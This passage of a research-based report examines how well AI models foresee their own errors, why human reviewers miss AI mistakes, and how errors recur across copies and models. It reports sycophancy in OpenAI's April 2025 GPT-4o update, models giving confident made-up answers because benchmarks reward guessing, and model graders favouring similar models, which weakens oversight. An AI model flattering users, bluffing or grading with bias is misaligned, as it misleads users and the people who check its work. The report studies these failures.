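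Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were clearly better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that looked only at calibration might therefore think its agent had become much better at flagging its own failures, when only its average confidence had become more realistic.

The τ-bench result comes from just 26 tasks, so when an agent fails only a few of them, there is little evidence about how well its confidence separates failures from successes. Rabanser and colleagues dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Agents looked less well calibrated on the full set, partly because errors in the answer key made rightly confident agents seem overconfident.

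These agents rated their confidence after doing the work, but it is often more useful to know beforehand whether to give it to them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except among the Claude models.

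In another experiment, the researchers offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Half the contracts were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. GPT-4.1 hardly became more selective as its failures mounted, and it made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do was modest and did not improve, but it was enough to earn a profit once the model became less willing to take risks.

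Experience within a single task helped less. On 499 longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every step. Only four were clearly better at predicting success after finishing than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

### Asking about effort and ability

A model's other ratings of its own work may predict its errors better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their answers from 1 to 10 in seven ways, including confidence, how much effort the task had taken and how able the model was to do it. For most models, a high effort rating or a low ability rating predicted a wrong answer better than low confidence did. The researchers tested only whether the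 ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and they don't assume that a model experiences effort.

On hard tasks, replacing confidence with each model's most informative rating improved discrimination by 6.7 percentage points for commercial models and 8.9 points for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best rating using the same answers they used to measure its benefit, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance. Effort is the best default, but confidence and ability ratings were often better for questions that mainly require recalling a fact.

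The ratings also helped some models decide when not to answer. In a separate test, models could decline hard questions after considering one or more of these ratings:

| Model | Right when it had to answer everything | Right on answered questions after considering confidence | Right on answered questions after considering confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |
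| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.8% | 53.2% |

Gemini's ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it seldom declined the questions it should have. An organisation using it would do better to collect the ratings and set its own rule for when to involve a person. Even in the best result in the table, almost half the answers were wrong, so nobody could rely on these models for such questions without checking their answers.

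Asking a model whether it is good at a whole type of work is less useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. Success at one prediction task often didn't carry over to another that used the same data. A model that is good at predicting from patient records who will miss an appointment might therefore be poor at predicting who will return to hospital, so the hospital would have to test it on each task separately.

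Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while processing a question, before it writes anything, to predict whether its answer will be right. The researchers used these predictions to send each mathematics or programming question to a suitable model. This routing could match the accuracy of a more expensive approach at 70% lower cost. The difficulty that the classifiers detected was specific to each model and differed systematically from what people judge to be difficult, which may help explain why people find it hard to foresee a model's failures.

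### Training an assessor

An assessor doesn't need access to the model's internal workings or its opinion of itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. Take thousands of questions with known answers, and record which ones the model gets right.
2. Convert the text of each question into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model will be right, using only some of the questions.
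4. Test the classifier on the remaining questions. For each one, it estimates the model's chance of success before the model has answered.

The researchers score an assessor by how much work the model could safely do with its help. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, and its owner will accept errors in at most 5% of the answers it gives. The owner ranks the questions by predicted success and lets the model answer as many from the top as the limit allows. If the top 300 contain 15 errors and any larger group would exceed the limit, the model can do 30% of the work. Staff must answer the other 700 questions, although the model would have got 465 of them right.

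Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 12 kinds of assessor on each of 41 models, using a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Most were barely better than chance, and some were worse. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the best assessor identified which was which about 70% of the time. When the owner accepted errors in up to 20% of answers, the best combinations of model and assessor could handle a good share of the questions. That share fell sharply when the limit was 10%, and it was close to zero for limits below 5%.

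The assessors did even worse on a set of unfamiliar reasoning tasks, where the combinations that had done best on the exam were no longer the best. High-stakes work often needs error rates well below 5%, so these simple assessors would leave almost all of it to people. Better ones may be possible, since the researchers meant theirs as a starting point.

### Rating what a question demands

These assessors can go wrong when questions with similar wording require very different abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead used ratings of what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and attention. A language model then used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

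In one well-known puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and worked out an ability profile for each. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring ability on one scale, they counted a question only if its demands on every other scale were no higher, so that those demands wouldn't distort the result. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4, and comparing the two numbers also shows the reason, which is that the question demands more logical reasoning than the model can usually manage.

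An assessor trained on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess produced a probability for each question. The guessing measure matters because a model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, and no assessor can predict which guesses will be correct.

The assessor based on demands ranked about 84% of pairs correctly on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks, and 75% on entire benchmarks that were new to it. A large language model retrained to predict success from the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but it fell to 79% on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The language model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings were available.

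Microsoft's article *ADeLe* says the method, since published in Nature, is about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version of the paper, 0.88 is the assessor's ranking score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. A ranking score isn't the share of correct predictions, and it doesn't directly show how many errors a reviewer would find.

The housing office from the first section makes these scores easier to interpret. Its supervisor can recheck 20 of 100 forms, and ten are wrong. If the predictions for right and wrong forms follow bell curves of equal width, and he checks the 20 forms with the lowest predicted success, he will find about this many errors:

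| Pairs the predictor ranks correctly | Example | Errors found, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Picking forms at random | 2 |
| 70% | Best assessors in *PredictaBoard* | 4 |
| 75% | Demand ratings, new benchmarks | 5 |
| 84% | Demand ratings, familiar tasks | 6 |

Failures are therefore far from random, but even the best of these assessors would miss four of the ten errors. The office might also do worse than the table suggests, because the 20 benchmarks mix very easy questions with very hard ones. That mix makes failures easier to predict than they would be in an office where most forms are alike.

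Stronger models may also be harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the assessor's ranking score fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for reasoning models, compared with 1 to 6 points for the other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a shortage of questions hard enough to reveal the limits of the best models. The newest OpenAI model they tested was o1, so the figures don't show how well the method works on models from late 2026.

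### How well experts know their own limits

Human professionals don't foresee all their errors either, but in the best available comparison they foresaw them much better than language models did. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists and 15 language models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. For example, a question might describe how researchers treated a material and ask what they measured. Each question went to experts in its subfield, three quarters of whom had doctorates. The study used experiments published after March 2025 and turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the results.

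The experts predicted about 20% of the results correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore act on an expert's prediction when she considers the result predictable, but a model's ratings would not help it decide which of the model's predictions to trust.

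However, the experts could vouch for only a small share of their answers. They were right only 20% of the time overall, so at most about a fifth of the questions could have been in the group with 80% accuracy.

Ordinary people answering everyday questions don't have this advantage over AI. Barkan and colleagues describe a study by Cash and others in which people and models answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better. Barkan and colleagues also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated and only a small fraction are very well calibrated.

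The two results are compatible if knowing one's limits depends on knowing the field. A chemist has seen many experiments contradict her expectations, while someone playing a trivia quiz may have little idea which of their beliefs are wrong. Professionals in high-stakes work would then know their limits better, but neither study tested doctors or lawyers on their own cases. Some professionals, such as loan officers, also wait years to learn whether they were right and may never develop the same sense of their limits.

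The experts' ratings also predict where AI will fail. In Sehwag and colleagues' study, models were more accurate on questions the experts considered feasible than on those they considered difficult, but the models' own ratings showed no such pattern. A hospital could therefore ask a specialist to mark doubtful cases before a model sees them, though she would still miss the model's errors on cases she finds easy.

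## Whether reviewers miss AI errors more often than human ones

Reviewers such as senior doctors, law firm partners and editors have usually spent years learning to spot the signs of doubtful work by a colleague. If AI errors lack those signs, reviewers may catch fewer of them.

### The signs of doubtful work

Suppose a trainee lawyer writes a memo that includes a point of shipping law he doesn't understand. He may say that he isn't sure. If he doesn't, he may still write about that point vaguely or clumsily, or skip the step he couldn't work out. His supervisor may also remember that his last memo on shipping was wrong. She can use these signs to decide where to look for a mistake, even though they don't show what it is.

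These signs work because people who don't know a subject usually write worse about it. A language model can write well without knowing the facts, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why. A model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised the date can only produce a plausible one. A sentence with the wrong date therefore reads as smoothly as one with the right date.

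Models often give wrong answers without expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that something is wrong, but a person who asked only once would not see it.

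A poor track record can also be harder to notice in software than in a colleague. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff could not have noticed these error rates because they saw one alert at a time.

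Telling people about an AI's poor record can help, but the wording matters. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with advice from an AI that was wrong 20% of the time. On the kind of sample where the advice was misleading, participants made errors 29% of the time if they were told nothing about the AI's record, 20% if they were told it was "80% correct", and 13% if they were told it was "20% wrong".

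People can bluff too, and some AI errors, like the advice to put glue on pizza, are obvious. The missing signs are a reason to expect reviewers to miss AI errors more often than human ones, but they don't show that this happens.

### Why models guess

A model could restore one of the missing signs by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace the tendency to guess to two stages of model development.

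The first stage is the initial training on text. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model that has completed only this stage should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Their proof uses the probability that a model assigns to every sentence it might write. These probabilities can also be used to sort true sentences from false ones. If they don't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will also write false ones. Its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting an even mix of true and false sentences. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text mentions them often.

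Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But they judge their progress by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a one-in-365 chance of earning a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

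OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's results. The last three show what each model would score per 100 questions if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost zero, one or three points.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
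| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs one point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs three points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses at least one point, both models do worse than a model that never answers, which would score zero.

The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. If an error costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points, or more than 90% sure when it is nine.

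Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that models can adjust to it as students do in an exam. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. All four declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too many, and every model scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points.

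The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. When no penalty was stated in the questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy, even though it removed two thirds of the errors. When the scoring rule was stated in the questions, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

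Some developers may prefer to train models to respond to the stated risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to answer or decline according to a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed to make behaviour vary with the target.

The scoring argument explains why a developer who pursues high benchmark scores would end up with a model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from this. Students have the same incentive and bluff in exams, but Kalai and colleagues point out that people learn outside school that bluffing has consequences. For example, a pharmacist who makes up a dose risks her career.

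### Experiments with planted errors

To find out how well reviewers catch AI errors, researchers usually plant wrong suggestions among correct ones. Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms in a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

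| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is with cases where the suggestion was right, not cases without one, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

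The experiment's suggestions were also wrong far more often than a real product's would be. With 30% of them wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would be right on about 62% of mammograms overall. If they reacted the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be right on about 77%. This is one reason such experiments don't contradict the MASAI trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support than without it.

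An AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This is clearer evidence of harm than the Dratsch experiment, because the same readers also judged the cases without help. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

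A language model gives the reviewer an argument to check as well as a rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

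The physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. They named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference in correct diagnoses, the physicians given flawed suggestions still got about 62% of those cases right. They resisted or ignored many of the errors, but missed far more diagnoses than they would have with sound advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

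Training in the medical specialty itself may protect people better. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. For senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 89.3% and 90.7%.

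Surprisingly, senior residents resisted bad advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study did. The size of the planted errors may explain this. The wrong risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew the field could easily see that they didn't fit the report. The residents also read written descriptions of the images, so they didn't have to find the abnormality themselves. The results are rough because each group had only ten residents.

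Reviewers' general attitude to AI may matter less than their knowledge of the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' attitude to AI and how reliable they thought the system was made no difference.

One large trial found no sign that doctors copied a language model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report with their history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex. A classifier used to tell from the specialists'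 notes which patients had talked to the chatbot did hardly better than guessing.

This is reassuring evidence, from real consultations, that specialists weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But it is weak evidence of whether they caught its errors. If a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis once in 50 patients, the notes as a whole would look much the same. There were also few disagreements in which copying could show, because the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in about two thirds of cases and rarely contradicted them. In many of the other cases, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Specialists also spent only about 15 seconds reading each report.

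Long-term use of AI might weaken reviewers' skills, an effect that single-session experiments can't detect. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the endoscopists did lose skill, they would also be less able to notice what the AI had missed.

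### The same wrong advice from a colleague

These experiments all show that wrong AI output can mislead professionals, but none tested whether a wrong suggestion from a human colleague would have misled them less. Zhou and colleagues' study of people judging models' answers also lacked this comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that separated right from wrong AI advice, but cites only three that compared how readily people accepted AI and human advice.

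*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made the missing comparison between advice attributed to AI and advice attributed to a person. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some physicians were told they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

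Wrong suggestions did a lot of harm under both labels. The radiologists did about 40% better with right suggestions than with wrong ones, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. When the suggestions were wrong, about 28% of the radiologists got every case wrong and 28% got every case right. Among the other physicians, about 42% got every such case wrong and 17% got every one right.

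The radiologists rated suggestions as poorer when these were labeled as AI, but were no better at rejecting the wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust AI will catch its mistakes.

The study gave each physician only two wrong suggestions, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the labels. Still, it suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to accept advice from anyone who seems qualified. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same X-rays, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. They may have followed that advice more readily, which would make them less accurate when it was wrong, but the experiment included only correct advice.

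When people only rate advice, they tend to rate it higher if it has a human label. Participants in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* rated medical advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought a person had written it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI-written advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality with an expert's label than with no label. Such ratings are a poor guide to what people do with the advice, as Gaube and colleagues' study of radiologists shows.

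Gaube and colleagues kept the wording and the mistakes the same under both labels, so their experiment couldn't show whether real AI errors are harder to spot. Sánchez found no study in his review that had directly tested the worry that fluent wording hides errors. The financial-advice study gives some evidence that AI doesn't always write more persuasively. When all the advice carried an AI label, readers found the experts' advice easier to read and less misleading than the AI's. But they were rating the advice in general, not looking for errors.

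A full test would collect real errors that professionals and a current model made on the same cases. Reviewers would see each error labeled as either human or AI work, without knowing who had actually made it. Comparing detection rates by label would show the effect of believing that a machine did the work, and comparing them by true source would show whether the wording or content of AI errors makes them harder to spot. If reviewers caught 70% of human errors and 50% of AI errors, about 90 errors of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided that a different reviewer judged each one.

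Even this test would leave out some of what happens at work. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* notes that its own experiment, which changes only the name of the source, ignores past performance and team discussion. Gaube and colleagues add that doctors typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then talk it through. An AI's suggestion may arrive before the doctor has formed a view, and may come with no indication of doubt. Reviewers could therefore miss more AI errors because of how an organisation uses the software, even if they are just as ready to believe a colleague.

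### Invented court cases

The best-known examples of AI errors that got past a professional come from law. In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The decisions had plausible names, courts and dates, and ChatGPT had told one of the lawyers that they were real. The airline's lawyers told the judge they couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

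Many others have made the same mistake since. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about filings with invented material.

Kalai and colleagues call references to books and articles a prominent source of invented answers. Their theory gives little reason to expect this, because authors publicise their work and most titles should appear in the training text more than once. The researchers suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same may be true of court decisions.

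Court cases invented by AI fit the claim that reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes humans make. A junior lawyer may misread a decision or cite one that a higher court has overturned, but she will rarely make one up. A partner reviewing her work therefore has more reason to check whether a case supports the argument than whether it exists.

The database can't show what share of invented cases reviewers catch, because it contains only those that came to a court's attention. It also doesn't show whether lawyers miss invented cases more often than they miss a colleague's mistakes.

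Once someone thinks to check, though, an invented court case is easy to detect. A search of a legal database will expose it, however well the brief is written, and the opposing lawyers have strong reason to search. In medicine, no opposing side is looking for a wrong diagnosis, and often no database could expose one. Even in court, a search only shows whether the case exists. If a model cites a real decision but misstates what the judge decided, someone has to read the decision to catch the error.

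## How far AI systems make the same mistakes

To catch AI errors that human reviewers may miss, an organisation could ask the same model again or have a different model check the work. Both cost much less than hiring a second professional, but they help only if the second answer doesn't repeat the mistake.

Running an AI system a second time helps less when more of an error recurs. Recurrence also explains how AI errors can seem random yet be the same in every copy.

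### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Suppose a city has 100 piano tuners and a model, asked three times how many there are, answers 800, 1,000 and 1,250. Its typical answer is ten times too high. Averaging more runs would bring the estimate closer to 1,000, not to 100. On the next question, the model might be ten times too low. Someone who asks each question once would see errors in both directions with no obvious pattern, although another copy of the model would make nearly the same errors.

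Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the two kinds of error in their study of rough estimates by 15 models. They counted errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and an answer ten times too low has an error of −1. Each error then has three parts:

error of one answer = model's average error on all questions + extra error on this question + variation between runs

If N runs are independent of each other once the question is fixed, as they were in this study, then averaging them gives:

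mean squared error = bias² + A + B / N

Here the bias is the model's average error on all questions, A is the variance, across questions, of each question's extra error, and B is the variance between runs of the same question. This is Kahneman's split into bias and noise, except that the bias can differ between questions. Repeating a question reduces only the last term.

For the median model, A made up 90.6% of the total of A and B. Averaging 30 answers removed almost all of B but left A unchanged. The typical size of the error fell by 1.7%, and by no more than 5.4% for any model. If the answers to each question had been right on average, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

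Letting the copies talk to each other did little more to reduce the error. In teams of five, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The spread of answers shrank by 93%, but A hardly changed. Debate and averaging together reduced the error by 2.1% and took 15 times as much computation as one answer. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved about as much. A supervisor who watched such a debate might think the copies' agreement had settled the question.

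In four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers vary more than four times as much, but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1%.

These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold for the best current models. The split also depends on the task. When the models estimated how many objects were in a container, A's share was lower, at 76%, and averaging cut one model's error by 21.7%.

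### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

Agents doing longer tasks vary more from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues scored how consistent each agent's five attempts at a task were. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a task's score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent always completes or never completes scores 1. A task that it completes four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that it completes three times out of five scores 0.04. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, reports average scores for the agents ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier version of the formula gave every task with mixed results a zero, which made agents look much less consistent than they are.

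An agent that nearly always fails can also get a high consistency score. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80. The score is therefore more useful alongside the agent's accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.829 for customer-service tasks. An agent with a 79.5% chance of success on every task would score about 0.48 over five runs, and one that always failed the same tasks and completed the rest would score 1. GPT-5.5 is about two thirds of the way from the first score to the second, so most of the variation in its success, but far from all of it, comes from the task.

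Repetition should therefore help agents more than it helped the estimators, but not on every task, because it favours the decision an agent usually makes, whether or not that decision is correct. If an agent makes the right decision about a refund 80% of the time, the majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If the agent is right only 20% of the time, the majority will be right 6% of the time.

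Voting across several runs also has to happen before the agent acts. An airline that wants to compare five decisions about a refund has to collect them as drafts, before any run pays the customer.

An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage only if its owner can find those tasks. This requires testing the agent against known answers, because rerunning it exposes only errors that vary from run to run.

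### One update that changed every copy

Because all copies of a model have the same recurring errors, a bad update can give every user a new error at the same time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

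OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the update in detail. During training, software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

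The new version of the model looked good in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. User ratings were a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people tend to like agreement.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Like Waymo's school bus fault, the problem spread quickly because one company controlled every copy, and the same control made it quick to reverse. The quick reversal also depended on users noticing the flattery, which is easy to recognise. An update that made a model slightly worse at answering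 questions about drug interactions might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Agreement between different models

Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the first, which has 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the figure given earlier, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, which has 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on the second leaderboard agreed more often than random choice would predict, so the result was not due to just a few related models.

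When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. On the four-option test, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate will do so on about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added about seven points and a shared architecture about eight. Choosing a second supplier therefore provides some protection, but less than a buyer might expect.

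κ, the measure of error correlation from the first section, doesn't show whether wrong answers match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to count whether two models give the same answer. The formula keeps its shape:

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is now the share of questions on which the models choose the same option. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, expected agreement is the chance that both are right, plus the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option:

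expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. They are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3, or 0.52. The two measures then compare as follows:

| Shared errors with the same wrong option (of 20) | κ | κₚ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
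| 20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

A supervisor comparing the two models' answers would see them disagree on all 20 shared errors in the first row and on none in the last, but κ is the same in both rows.

Goel and colleagues' measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, where these probabilities are available. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another does the reverse, the measure treats them as similar because their probabilities are close, even though their top choices differ.

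Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both sets of questions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Models that grade other models

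Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. A grader with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models. The overstatement was often largest for models from the grader's own company. The graders also understated the accuracy of stronger models and sometimes marked those models' right answers as wrong.

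In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. All nine models used as graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Preventing models from grading themselves is therefore not enough to make the grades fair.

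### Hiring with several models

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to examine how agreement between models could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. Somewhat more got none when the firms were limited to one company's models, or to the latest model from each of five companies, and far more got none when every firm used the same model.

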